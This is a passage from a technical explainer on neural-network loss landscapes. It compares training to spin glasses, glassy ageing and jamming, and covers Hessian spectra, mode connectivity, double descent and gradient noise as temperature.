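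The spacing formula holds for a wide range of symmetric random matrices with very different overall spectra, and even for the energy levels of atomic nuclei. That result therefore supports using random matrices to study Hessians, but it does not support the spin glass in particular, or the band, because the critical-point counts depend on the overall spectrum. Later work models the Hessian as a random matrix without assuming a spin glass. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) builds a model of the Hessian that includes outliers and compares the predicted outliers with experiments. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, also used random-matrix models to derive a new variant of a popular optimiser.

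### Linear networks without bad minima

Kawaguchi ruled out bad local minima in deep linear networks without assuming random couplings. For a squared loss that includes the real labels, and under mild conditions on the data, he proved that every local minimum is global and that every other critical point is a saddle. The proof covers any depth and any layer widths.

Depth does add a different kind of obstacle. Take a network with one weight per layer that should output 1 for the input 1. With two weights, the loss is ½(w_2w_1 − 1)². At w_1 = w_2 = 0 its curvatures are +1 and −1, and the loss falls along the direction of negative curvature. With three weights, the loss is ½(w_3w_2w_1 − 1)², and all the curvatures at zero are zero. The point is still a saddle, because making all three weights slightly positive lowers the loss, but this cannot be detected from the Hessian. Kawaguchi showed that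 such saddles exist in linear networks with two or more hidden layers but not in those with one.

He then extended the theorem to ReLU networks using weaker forms of two of the seven assumptions he lists for the spin-glass model. He still assumes that all paths are equally likely to be active, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging the network's output over this activity gives a linear network, to which the theorem applies. This version restores the labels and doesn't need Gaussian inputs, redundant parameters or a spherical constraint on the weights. But it still relies on the assumption that Baskerville and colleagues found to fail in real networks, and the averaging removes the nonlinearity.

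*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof that linear networks have no bad local minima, by showing that each local minimum of a deep network corresponds to one of a shallow network. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to any convex, differentiable loss, provided the narrowest layer is the input or the output. It also shows that bad minima can appear if the loss has kinks. The absolute and hinge losses in the spin-glass derivation have kinks, so the extended result does not cover them.

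### More weights than examples

Practical networks are nonlinear, but they often have far more weights than training examples. To see why this could help, take a squared loss with an error r_i on each of n examples. Its Hessian is

(1/n) Σ (∇r_i ∇r_iᵀ + r_i ∇²r_i)

The first term never curves down, so any downward curvature comes from the second, which disappears if the network fits every example. Only the first term then remains, and it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. With ten million weights, 50,000 examples and one output, at least 99.5% of directions are therefore flat to second order, which is a simple explanation for a spike of eigenvalues at zero. In a large spin glass, by contrast, a typical minimum inside the band has no flat directions. Granziol suggests that the spike may also explain why paths of low loss connect many solutions.

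Making a network very wide can rule out most critical points with nonzero training error. Suppose there are n training examples and the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, and let Φ be the matrix of their outputs on those examples. At any critical point, the derivatives with respect to the output weights are zero, so Φᵀr = 0, where r is the list of errors. If Φ has rank n, then r = 0 and the network fits every example. The argument holds for any labels and any nonlinearity in the earlier layers.

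However, its conditions are demanding. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, it needs a layer of 60,000 neurons, while the networks of Choromanska and colleagues had at most 500. The rank condition can also fail at any width. If all the neurons in a ReLU layer without bias terms are off for every example, the output is zero and no small change in the weights affects it, so the network is at a bad local minimum.

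The loss landscape of a wide network still contains this trap, but random initialisation makes the network very unlikely to start in it. Each first-layer neuron starts with a one-in-two chance of being off for a given example. The probability that all of them are off together is about one in 34 million for 25 neurons and 3 × 10^−151 for 500. Wider networks can therefore avoid at least one kind of bad minimum more reliably, even without an energy band.

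Symmetry explains why solutions are so numerous. Swapping two hidden neurons and their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 500 neurons gives up to 500!, or about 10^1134, copies of every solution, all with the same loss. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged, which turns isolated minima into continuous families. These operations copy bad minima as well as good ones, so symmetry alone does not explain why training so rarely ends in a bad one.

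Kawaguchi cites a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard. An algorithm that could efficiently train every network on every dataset would therefore also solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no efficient solution. Unless such an algorithm exists, any guarantee that practical networks are easy to train will have to assume something about the data, the width or the starting weights.

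## Does training slow down and get stuck like a glass?

Glass physics also offers a comparison for how training moves among minima, which counting them does not show. A glass is a material that cooled too fast to settle into its lowest-energy arrangement. Physicists recognise one because it keeps moving, ever more slowly, without reaching equilibrium.

### After a sudden cooling

*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) compares training from random weights to a quench, a sudden cooling from a very high temperature. After a quench, the energy of a glass falls slowly, as a power of time or of the logarithm of time rather than exponentially. It then levels off above the lowest possible value.

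The motion slows down too. To measure this, researchers record the weights (or spins) at a waiting time t_w after the start, and again after a further time t. The two-time mean square displacement is

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/N) Σ [w_i(t_w + t) − w_i(t_w)]²

where N is the number of weights. In equilibrium it depends only on t. In a glass it also depends on t_w, because an older system takes longer to move a given distance. This is called ageing. Many glasses also show caging, in which particles rattle about among their neighbours before they escape, and the displacement curve has a plateau until they do.

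The spherical spin glass with three-spin interactions slows down because, as it descends, the number of downhill directions shrinks and the energy surface around it becomes nearly flat. Energy barriers do not explain the slowdown, because crossing them would take a time that grows exponentially with the number of spins, far longer than any simulation of a large system.

Ageing alone is not evidence of a rugged landscape, because even a single weight can age with no barrier to cross. On the loss w⁴/4, gradient descent with very small steps follows dw/dt = −w³, so after a long time t the weight is close to 1/√(2t). Halving the remaining distance to the minimum then takes another 3t, which is 300 time units at t = 100 and 3,000 at t = 1,000. In a parabola with curvature h, halving the distance takes (ln 2)/h at any age. The weight slows down on w⁴/4 because the curvature at the minimum is zero.

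### Ageing on the way down

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network with SGD at a constant learning rate, in most cases continuing long after the network had fitted every training example. The four were a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, a fully connected network with 90,000, an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) with 20 million, and a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. They report about 300 million weights for the last one, although 10,000 neurons with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would have only about 31 million.

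Training went through three stages in all four cases. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally flattened out near zero. The displacement curves changed behaviour at about the same times. They did not depend on the waiting time t_w in the first stage, and they showed ageing in the second.

In the last stage, the curves for different t_w coincided again after Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each by the strength of the gradient noise at t_w. Apart from changes in the noise, the weights diffused at the bottom of the landscape in the same way at any age. The residual network is weaker evidence for this, because its runs were too short to fully reach the last stage.

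Training resembles a glass in its middle stage but not at the end. The spin glass keeps ageing and stays near the top of the energy range where its minima lie, while the networks reached almost zero loss. The networks' displacement curves also had no plateau. Theory suggests that the network with 10,000 hidden neurons has no barriers, yet it aged like the others, so the likely cause of the ageing is the growing number of flat directions.

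An underparameterised network behaved differently. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10, the loss appeared to level off well above zero. The displacement curves for different ages coincided at short times and then separated, as in the spin glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates the two cases, with flat directions dominating in large networks and bad minima in small ones.

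### Testing networks with thermal noise

SGD is a poor model of a cooled material because its noise changes over time and depends on the weights. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, called it "highly unphysical" and used Langevin dynamics, whose noise temperature they could set, for nearly all their measurements of motion. They first ran SGD to bring the weights into a basin quickly.

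The study involved about 10,000 networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. Each had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and many took more than a hundred hours of processor time to train. Kerr Winter and Janssen measured the share of weights still within a small distance ε of their positions at t_w, and defined the relaxation time as the time this share took to fall to 90%.

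Unlike in a glass, the relaxation time in these networks did not become infinite at any temperature above zero. At high temperatures it was proportional to 1/T. At low temperatures it stopped depending on temperature in underparameterised networks and in those with a penalty on large weights, because the slope of the loss drove the motion. In overparameterised networks it kept growing as 1/T, so it became infinite only at T = 0, where there was neither noise nor a slope to move the weights.

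There was no caging either. Some displacement curves had a small plateau at short times, but the plateau also appeared at zero temperature, so it did not come from noise pushing the weights out of a trap. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that basins in the loss have no typical size, unlike the cages in a material, which are about as wide as a particle.

Two other results were more like those seen in glasses. The share of weights near their starting point fell with time t as t^−0.48, close to the t^−0.5 predicted by a simplified theory of glasses. Curves for different temperatures coincided when time was measured in units of the relaxation time, a property called time-temperature superposition.

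But weights that diffuse freely would give both results at high temperature. If each has diffusion constant D, the share within ε of the start at late times is about

ε/√(πDt)

This falls as t^−0.5 and, since D is proportional to T, depends only on the product of temperature and time, so the curves coincide after rescaling. The low-temperature curves need another explanation, because there the slope of the loss moves the weights faster than free diffusion would. So neither the exponent nor the superposition is strong evidence of a glass.

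Kerr Winter and Janssen also found that at low temperatures some weights moved much more than others, as particles do in a glass. Ageing appeared in underparameterised networks and in those with a weight penalty, but not in overparameterised networks. This need not contradict the earlier experiments, in which Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw overparameterised networks age while the loss was still falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring only after SGD had brought their overparameterised networks to a flat region near zero loss.

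### Ageing does not depend on the number of minima

In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, Hertz and Tyrcha (2025) looked more closely at networks that could only just fit their data. They trained recurrent networks, in which neurons also receive signals from the previous time step, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. The time needed to reach a given loss grew roughly as 1/(w − w_c), where w is the number of neurons per layer and w_c is a critical width. With two hidden layers and a target loss of 0.01, w_c was about 64, so shrinking the layers from 84 neurons to 74 would roughly double the training time. Some spin glasses slow down in the same way near a phase transition.

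Networks with 30 neurons per layer were too small to fit the data. Their displacement depended mainly on the ratio t/t_w once t was comparable to t_w, so a network ten times as old took ten times as long to move the same distance. Networks with 90 neurons per layer also aged at first, but the pattern broke down when the loss approached its final value. The ageing results come from a single run at each width. Hertz and Tyrcha describe Kerr Winter and Janssen as having found caging, but the March 2025 version of Kerr Winter and Janssen's paper reports none.

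In *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022) found a weaker dependence on age. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the time to move a fixed distance grew as t_w^0.709, so a network ten times as old took only about five times as long. Unlike Hertz and Tyrcha, they did not correct for changes in gradient noise, which may account for part of the difference.

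They also compared networks whose minima other researchers had already searched for. Each had about 70 parameters and predicted which stable shape a group of three atoms would settle into. The searches had found about 10 minima for the network with one hidden layer, 1,000 with two and 10,000 with three, yet all three networks aged at about the same rate. A chain with one neuron in each of three layers aged in a similar way, even though the search had found only a single pair of minima for it, so counting minima would not have predicted how fast these networks slow down.

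The optimiser can matter more. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. This direction also aged, meaning that it turned more slowly as training went on. Under SGD it partly settled, while under Adam it kept turning until it was almost unrelated to its earlier orientation. The data and architecture were the same, so the loss function alone does not determine whether training looks like a glass.

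Layers can also age at different rates, which an average over all the weights can hide. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) describes a model network in which the central layers reached equilibrium while those near the input and output were still far from it.

When large language models are pretrained, the loss also drops quickly at first and then falls slowly for a long time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes an explanation in which the weights aren't trapped but move slowly along the floor of a valley while bouncing between its steep sides. Lowering the learning rate damps the bouncing, so the loss falls quickly. This would explain why it works well to keep the learning rate constant for a long period and then decay it fast.

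### Grokking with and without barriers

During the delay before it generalises, a grokking network looks like a system stuck in a glassy state. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, tested this on a one-layer transformer that learned to compute x² + y modulo 67. They copied a network at different points in training, added tiny random changes to the weights at each step, and measured how similar the copies remained. Copies made at the start grew apart, then their similarity stayed roughly constant during the delay, and they separated further around when the network generalised. Copies made later stayed almost identical for much longer.

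Chan and colleagues interpret this as ageing, but copies that start out identical and barely move will stay similar in almost any landscape. By the start of the delay, the distance the weights moved in 20 passes through the data had fallen from about 1 to 0.01, and it later approached 0.0001.

They also adapted a method that speeds up glass simulations by swapping particles. Randomly exchanging about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the path of the weights became too straight shortened the delay substantially. Large random changes to the weights produced a similar speed-up, so the benefit does not depend on swapping. Earlier work on the same task had found no overall barrier in loss or entropy between memorising and generalising, which suggests that the weights were moving slowly rather than being held back by a barrier.

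By contrast, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds real barriers in a solvable model with a penalty on large weights. Gradient noise eventually carries the network over a barrier, after a time τ that satisfies

ln τ ∝ B/η

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would roughly square the escape time, turning 1,000 steps into a million. This is a much sharper prediction than a general resemblance to glass, but it still needs testing on standard grokking tasks. It cannot cover every case, because Chan and colleagues used the full dataset at every step, which leaves no gradient noise to drive an escape.

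### Paths between solutions

Another way to look for barriers is to train two networks separately and measure the loss along paths between their weights. The loss usually rises steeply along a straight line. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues, and independently Felix Draxler and colleagues, found curved paths between trained image classifiers along which the loss stayed nearly as low as at the ends. A path with a single bend could be enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues cite related work in which the rise in loss along such paths shrinks as networks grow.

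A small example shows why straight lines between solutions are misleading and why extra neurons help. Take a network with two ReLU neurons that has to output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. The neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1, so the first responds to the positive input and the second to the negative input. Both have output weight 1, so the network is correct on both inputs. Swapping the neurons gives a second solution.

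Halfway along the straight line between these two solutions, both incoming weights are zero. The network then outputs 0 for both inputs, and the mean squared error is 1. A better path moves one neuron at a time, but a neuron's incoming weight must still pass through zero at some point. The other neuron can then respond to only one of the inputs, so the error reaches at least 0.5.

A spare third neuron with output weight zero removes the barrier:

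1. Give the spare neuron the same incoming weight as the first. This has no effect on the output.
2. Move the first neuron's output weight to the spare neuron gradually, keeping the sum at 1.
3. Change the first neuron's incoming weight to −1, which now has no effect either.
4. Repeat the process to move the second neuron's role to the first, and the spare neuron's role to the second.

The error is zero throughout. With enough spare neurons, solutions that look isolated along a straight line can belong to one connected region.

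The barrier in this example disappears even without a spare neuron if we relabel the two neurons before comparing the solutions. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, after a suitable reordering of neurons, the straight line between two networks trained with SGD would usually have no barrier. There are too many orderings to try them all, so practical methods match neurons with similar weights or activity.

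In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa used such methods to remove the barrier between two residual networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, each 32 times as wide as the standard version. Barriers remained in narrower networks and early in training. The researchers also constructed a case in which no reordering removes the barrier.

The same year, Keller Jordan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two networks reduces the variation in their neurons' activity, which damages the output even when the neurons match well. After they corrected for this, reordering the neurons lowered the barrier by 90% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and by 74% for the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet.

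These experiments compare only solutions that training has already reached, so they cannot rule out bad minima elsewhere. A barrier between two good solutions does not necessarily slow training, which only needs to reach one of them.

### When exponentially many bad minima do no harm

Bad minima can be plentiful and still have little effect on training. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* using the spiked matrix-tensor model, where the task is to recover a hidden vector from noisy data. The data consist of a matrix containing products of two components of the vector, with noise of variance Δ_2, and a tensor, here containing products of three components, with noise of variance Δ_3. The tensor makes the loss rugged, like the energy of a spin glass, while the matrix adds a smoother slope towards the hidden vector.

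Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a random starting point. If the signal is weak, the loss levels off at the threshold energy. The most numerous minima lie at this energy, and they are barely stable because the distribution of their curvatures is a semicircle whose lower edge is at zero.

A stronger signal adds a downhill push towards the hidden vector. With s = 1/Δ_2 as the strength of the matrix signal, one curvature separates from the semicircle and becomes negative when

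s² > s + 2/Δ_3

For Δ_3 = 1 this gives s > 2. The minima that would have trapped gradient flow have then become saddles, each with a way down towards the answer. Four cases with Δ_3 = 1 show the change:

| Signal strength s | Separate curvature at threshold | Exponentially many bad minima | Result of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | Yes | Stuck at threshold |
| 1.9 | None | Yes | Stuck at threshold |
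| 2.3 | −0.02 | Yes | Finds the signal |
| 2.7 | −0.10 | No | Finds the signal |

At s = 2.3 the loss levels off near the threshold before it falls, so training would look like a failure if it were stopped early. Many deeper minima are still stable, but in a very large system gradient flow almost never reaches them from a random start. Someone who only counted minima would wrongly expect gradient flow to fail until the last bad ones disappeared.

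The threshold of 2 agrees with earlier numerical estimates, but Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived it with physicists' methods and did not prove it rigorously. Approximate message passing does better than gradient flow on this problem, succeeding whenever s is above 1.

Training can also get stuck without being trapped in a minimum. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) considers a case with only a tensor signal and fresh noise at every step. The overlap m with the hidden vector changes at a rate of about rm² − λm, where r is the signal strength and λm is the rate at which noise pulls m back towards zero. A random start in a million dimensions has an overlap of about 0.001, so m tends to grow only if r is more than about 1,000 times λ. Physicists call this obstacle an entropic barrier, because almost every direction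 in a large space is nearly perpendicular to the right one.

### Following the trajectory

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues obtained the same threshold from dynamical mean-field theory, a method from glass physics that follows the motion itself and does not assume equilibrium. Bonnaire and colleagues derive it for a perceptron with N weights and αN random examples. They single out one weight and calculate how it affects all the others and how they act back on it. When N is large, one weight has only a slight effect on the output for each example, so a linear approximation is enough. The result is an equation for a single typical weight:

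dw/dt = −[λ(t) + αν(t)] w(t) − α ∫ R(t, t′) w(t′) dt′ + F(t)

The integral runs over all earlier times t′. λ keeps the weights on a sphere, and ν is the average curvature of the loss on one example. The memory function R describes how earlier values of this weight affect it now, through the changes they caused in the other weights. The random force F is the combined pull of many random examples on one weight, which behaves like noise even though gradient flow itself has none.

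The functions ν and R and the statistics of F are averages over the motion that the equation describes, so researchers start with a guess for them, simulate many copies of the single weight, calculate new averages, and repeat until the values stop changing. This gives the loss, the overlap with a teacher and the displacement at every time, without training the full network. The equations are much simpler for the spherical spin glass, and their solution provided the glass curves that Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared with real networks.

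For networks with a hidden layer, the theory predicts delays that do not come from barriers. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) considers a network with m hidden neurons that learns random labels. From one common kind of initialisation, the training error falls in two steps, the first at times of order 1/m and the second at times of order 1. If the network is ten times as wide, the gap between the steps is therefore about ten times as long relative to the duration of the first step. Numerical curves for several widths show both steps.

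*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to networks whose neurons square their input, and allows for ageing. It divides the motion into a fast part that behaves the same at any age and a slow part that never settles. This division is an assumption carried over from work on spin glasses, and it has to be consistent with the equations.

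Mathematicians have proved the equations of dynamical mean-field theory in some cases, and researchers have extended them to SGD and to momentum. But the theory lets the number of weights go to infinity while keeping the training time fixed, so it leaves out anything that takes longer in larger networks, including escapes over barriers that grow with network size. The perceptron calculation also assumes, as the equilibrium theory does, that the inputs have independent random components.

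## The point at which a network can just fit its data

In the ageing experiments, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons reached almost zero loss and one with 10 did not. The fitting threshold, also called the interpolation threshold, lies between these sizes. It is the smallest size at which training can fit every example. Physicists compare it to jamming, which happens in sand, foam and other collections of particles that repel each other on contact. At low density the particles can rearrange until none overlap, but above a critical density some must overlap and the packing becomes rigid.

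### Overlapping particles and unfitted examples

In the simplest model of jamming, two spheres of radius R whose centres are a distance r apart have an overlap Δ = 2R − r. The energy is the sum of Δ²/2 over all pairs with positive Δ. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, pointed out that a common loss has the same form. Suppose each label y is +1 or −1, and the network should give an output f with the correct sign and a size of at least 1. The shortfall of an example is Δ = 1 − yf, and the quadratic hinge loss is

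L = (1/2P) Σ Δ², summed over examples with Δ > 0

where P is the number of examples. An example with yf = 1.3 adds nothing to this sum. One with yf = 0.8 has the correct sign but still counts as unfitted, with a shortfall of 0.2. The loss is zero only when no example has a shortfall.

| Packed particles | Network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the particles | Weights |
| Pair of particles | Training example |
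| Overlap | Shortfall |
| Contact energy | Hinge loss |
| Density | Examples per weight, P/N |

Here N is the total number of weights. The hinge loss is also a realistic choice, since an advanced classifier trained with it misclassified 3.61% to 3.82% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.72% for the more common cross-entropy loss.

### An upper limit from counting

Geiger and colleagues derived a limit on the threshold by counting equations and weights. Suppose a network with N weights is slightly too small to fit its data and leaves N_Δ examples unfitted. As the network grows towards the threshold, the shortfall on each of these examples shrinks to zero, so the weights must satisfy N_Δ equations. Independent equations usually have a common solution only if N_Δ is at most N.

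Stability also sets a lower limit on N_Δ. As with the squared loss, the Hessian has two terms. The first makes the loss curve upwards in at most N_Δ directions and leaves the rest flat. The second multiplies each shortfall by its second derivatives. It is tiny near the threshold, but it determines whether the loss curves downwards in those flat directions. If the second term has N₋ negative eigenvalues, the network can be at a minimum only when N_Δ is at least N₋.

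For spheres, the second term is negative in every direction, because moving a sphere sideways past its neighbour always increases the distance between them. Spheres therefore jam with exactly as many contacts as degrees of freedom. Ellipses can rotate into each other, so they jam with fewer contacts, and networks behave like ellipses. For ReLU networks with random data, a non-rigorous symmetry argument suggests that half of the second term's eigenvalues are negative. Kinks in the ReLU function stabilise a further 21% to 25% of directions, so N_Δ must be at least about N/4. Since N_Δ cannot exceed P, training can get stuck only if N is below about 4P.

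According to this argument, large networks avoid bad minima because too few examples remain unfitted to block every direction that lowers the loss. The argument does not assume that the loss is a spin glass, but it does assume that the output responds to all the weights, which fails if, for example, a whole ReLU layer is off. It also uses the share of kinks measured after training, so it cannot guarantee in advance that a network will avoid bad minima.

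### Which predictions held

Geiger and colleagues trained networks of about 8,000 weights on random inputs with random labels. Fitting failed once there were between 2.8 and 2.9 examples per weight, compared with 2 for a perceptron. For P examples, the threshold was therefore about 0.35P weights, roughly an eleventh of the limit of 4P. At that point the number of unfitted examples per weight jumped from 0 to about 0.75, within the predicted range of 0.25 to 1. On handwritten digits it jumped to about 0.5.

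The theory also predicted that, near the threshold, the Hessian's eigenvalue spectrum would have a spike at zero from flat directions, then a gap, then a continuous band. The first term of the measured Hessian had this spectrum. In the full Hessian of ReLU networks, the second term blurred the spike, and in tanh networks the gap was not visible at the losses reached. The gap is a stronger test of the theory than the spike, because any network with many more weights than examples has a spike at zero.

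The exponents for networks differ from those for jammed spheres. Near jamming, the number of sphere pairs with a small overlap Δ scales as Δ^0.42, and the number separated by a small gap g scales as g^−0.41. Geiger and colleagues fitted the corresponding distributions of shortfalls and surpluses in networks, and found exponents of about 0.3 and −0.2 for ReLU networks and 0.2 and −0.16 for tanh networks. They had no theory for these values. Because the exponents change with the activation function, they are not universal in the physicist's sense.

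Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, did recover the sphere exponents in two-layer networks with only the first layer trained, where the number of unfitted examples at jamming equalled the number of weights. In some of their models, a different power law appeared before the universal one. Geiger and colleagues' fits span only about a factor of 100, so they could reflect such an intermediate range. Even for linear regression, *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) describes universal behaviour near the threshold as expected but reports no known demonstration based on the renormalisation group, the standard theory of why different materials share exponents.

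### What moves the threshold

For random data, the threshold number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. For handwritten digits, the threshold is lower and grows more slowly, and Kerr Winter and Janssen put it at about 0.18 weights per example. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, could not tell whether the threshold for digits grows without limit or levels off. Nobody has derived the threshold's growth from the structure of the images.

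The threshold changed little with depth or with the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy. But the recurrent networks that Hertz and Tyrcha trained on Bach chorales needed fewer weights when they were deeper. To reach a loss of 0.01, they needed about 20,900 weights with one hidden layer, 18,100 with two and 15,000 with five.

The threshold also depends on how training starts and how long it lasts. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020, *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*) varied the scale of the network's output at the start of training. At scales where networks generalised well, they also tended to need fewer weights to fit the data. Kerr Winter and Janssen found that training from some starting points failed to reach zero loss even well above the threshold.

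The measured threshold marks where a particular training procedure succeeds, which may not be where solutions first exist. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a solvable model in which these two thresholds are separate. Between them, solutions exist but are conjectured to be hard to find. Learning becomes easy only when the network is large enough for dense clusters of solutions to join up.

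### The peak in linear regression

Traditional statistics suggests that a model with enough parameters to fit its data exactly will do badly on new data, and this is right near the threshold. Spigler and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on handwritten digits and found that the test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the threshold, and then fell again slowly. This pattern is called double descent.

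Linear regression shows where such a peak can come from. Suppose a teacher with N weights w* produces labels y = w*·x + ξ, where the inputs have independent Gaussian components of variance 1 and the noise ξ has variance σ². Stack the P inputs as the rows of a matrix X. If P is greater than N, least squares gives

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so ŵ − w* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀξ

The error on new inputs, not counting their own noise, is |ŵ − w*|². Its average over the noise is σ² Σ 1/s_k, where the s_k are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. A direction in which the inputs barely vary has a small s_k, so a little noise in the labels causes a large error in the weights. For large P and N, the smallest eigenvalue is close to (√P − √N)², which goes to zero as P approaches N. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

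error = σ²N/(P − N − 1)

If P is less than N, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. It misses the part of w* that lies outside the P directions covered by the examples, so

error = |w*|²(1 − P/N) + σ²P/(N − P − 1)

With N = 100, |w*|² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give:

| Examples P | Error from missing directions | Error from noise | Total |
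|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 102 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 more than triples the error. At 99, 100 and 101 examples the average error is infinite.

Physicists knew of this peak long before deep learning. Around 1990, Anders Krogh and John Hertz calculated how noise degrades a linear perceptron near P = N, and Manfred Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel and colleagues found a peak for a perceptron classifier trained by a least-squares rule. In 1991, Yann LeCun, Ido Kanter and Sara Solla derived the spectrum of eigenvalues that produces it, though they were studying training time. Huang and Deng trace the essential structure of double descent to the physics of perceptrons.

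The regression model explains the peak but not why very large networks do so well. With P fixed at 100, the error falls to about 0.75 at N = 200, then climbs back to 0.93 at N = 1,000 because the examples cover a shrinking part of the teacher. Spigler and colleagues note that the perceptron's test error also rises again with size, whereas their deep networks' test error kept falling.

### The peak in deep networks

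Deep networks have their peak at the fitting threshold, which is usually not at P = N. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, explained it through the size of the output. Multiplying the output by 10 has the same effect as reducing the required margin from 1 to 0.1. Suppose that, with the output held at a fixed size, fitting the data with a small margin m takes N* + Bm weights, where N* is the threshold and B a constant. A network with N weights can then manage only a margin of (N − N*)/B, so it has to enlarge its output by a factor of

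B/(N − N*)

Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the output. The output also fluctuates more, which makes the boundary between the two classes unreliable. The measured outputs were consistent with this formula, but Geiger and colleagues adjusted N* to make the data follow a power law, so the test is weaker than it looks.

Geiger and colleagues tested their account of the second descent more independently. Random initial weights make each trained network slightly different, and their theory predicts that these differences shrink as N^−1/4, where N is the number of weights. The test error caused by these differences should shrink as the square, N^−1/2, so a hundred times as many weights would cut it to a tenth. When they left the exponent free, the fit gave −0.42 instead of −0.5. They attribute the difference to corrections that are still large at these sizes.

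If the differences between networks cause the extra error, averaging their outputs should remove it. Averaging 20 networks made the test error nearly flat above the threshold. Averaging also helped convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Single networks slightly above the threshold classified 67% to 72% of images correctly, while averages of 20 reached almost 81%. Much larger single networks reached 77.5%.

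*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* calculates the threshold for networks whose neurons square their input. In its numerical results, the threshold appears to coincide with the peak in test error.

### Removing the peak

In regression, a penalty λ|w|² changes the factor 1/s_k in the noise term to s_k/(s_k + λ)², which is at most 1/(4λ). With λ = 25 in the example above, noise adds at most 0.25 to the error for any number of examples. Early stopping works similarly, because gradient descent learns the directions with small eigenvalues last. In Spigler and colleagues' deep networks, stopping at the lowest test error removed the peak.

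A weight penalty also removes the sharp threshold, because the total loss can no longer be zero unless every weight is zero. With cross-entropy the threshold remains but is less sharp. This loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights of a network that fits every example keep growing until training stops. Hertz and Tyrcha found the same slowing near the threshold with both cross-entropy and the hinge loss, so the slowing, at least, does not depend on the hinge loss.

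### Language models

Large language models are usually far from the threshold during pretraining because developers commonly use 20 or more training tokens per weight. Text also differs from the datasets that the jamming argument covers, which exclude identical inputs with different labels. The same words can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model of the language has a loss above zero. Long passages rarely repeat exactly, however, so a large enough model could in principle memorise its training text.

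In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If each token carried only 2 bits of information, training on 20 tokens per weight would supply 40 bits per weight, about eleven times that capacity. In smaller experiments, they saw double descent begin roughly when the dataset contained more information than the model could store. The threshold is therefore more likely to matter when developers fine-tune a large model for many passes on a small dataset, where early stopping and weight penalties are already common precautions.

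## Gradient noise as a temperature

In the experiments with Langevin dynamics, researchers set the temperature. Ordinary training has no temperature setting, so any temperature must come from the learning rate, the batch size and the spread of the gradients.

### From random batches to a Gibbs distribution

With batch size B, the batch gradient equals the full gradient ∇L plus a random error with covariance C/B, where C is the covariance of the single-example gradients. Take k steps of SGD, few enough that ∇L hardly changes. On average they move the weights by −ηk∇L. The k errors are independent, so their variances add up to kη²C/B. If we measure time as t = ηk, the average movement is −t∇L and the variance is tηC/B. For small steps, this gives the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

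dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηC(w)/B) dW

where dW is a small step of Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The learning rate and the batch size appear only as the ratio η/B.

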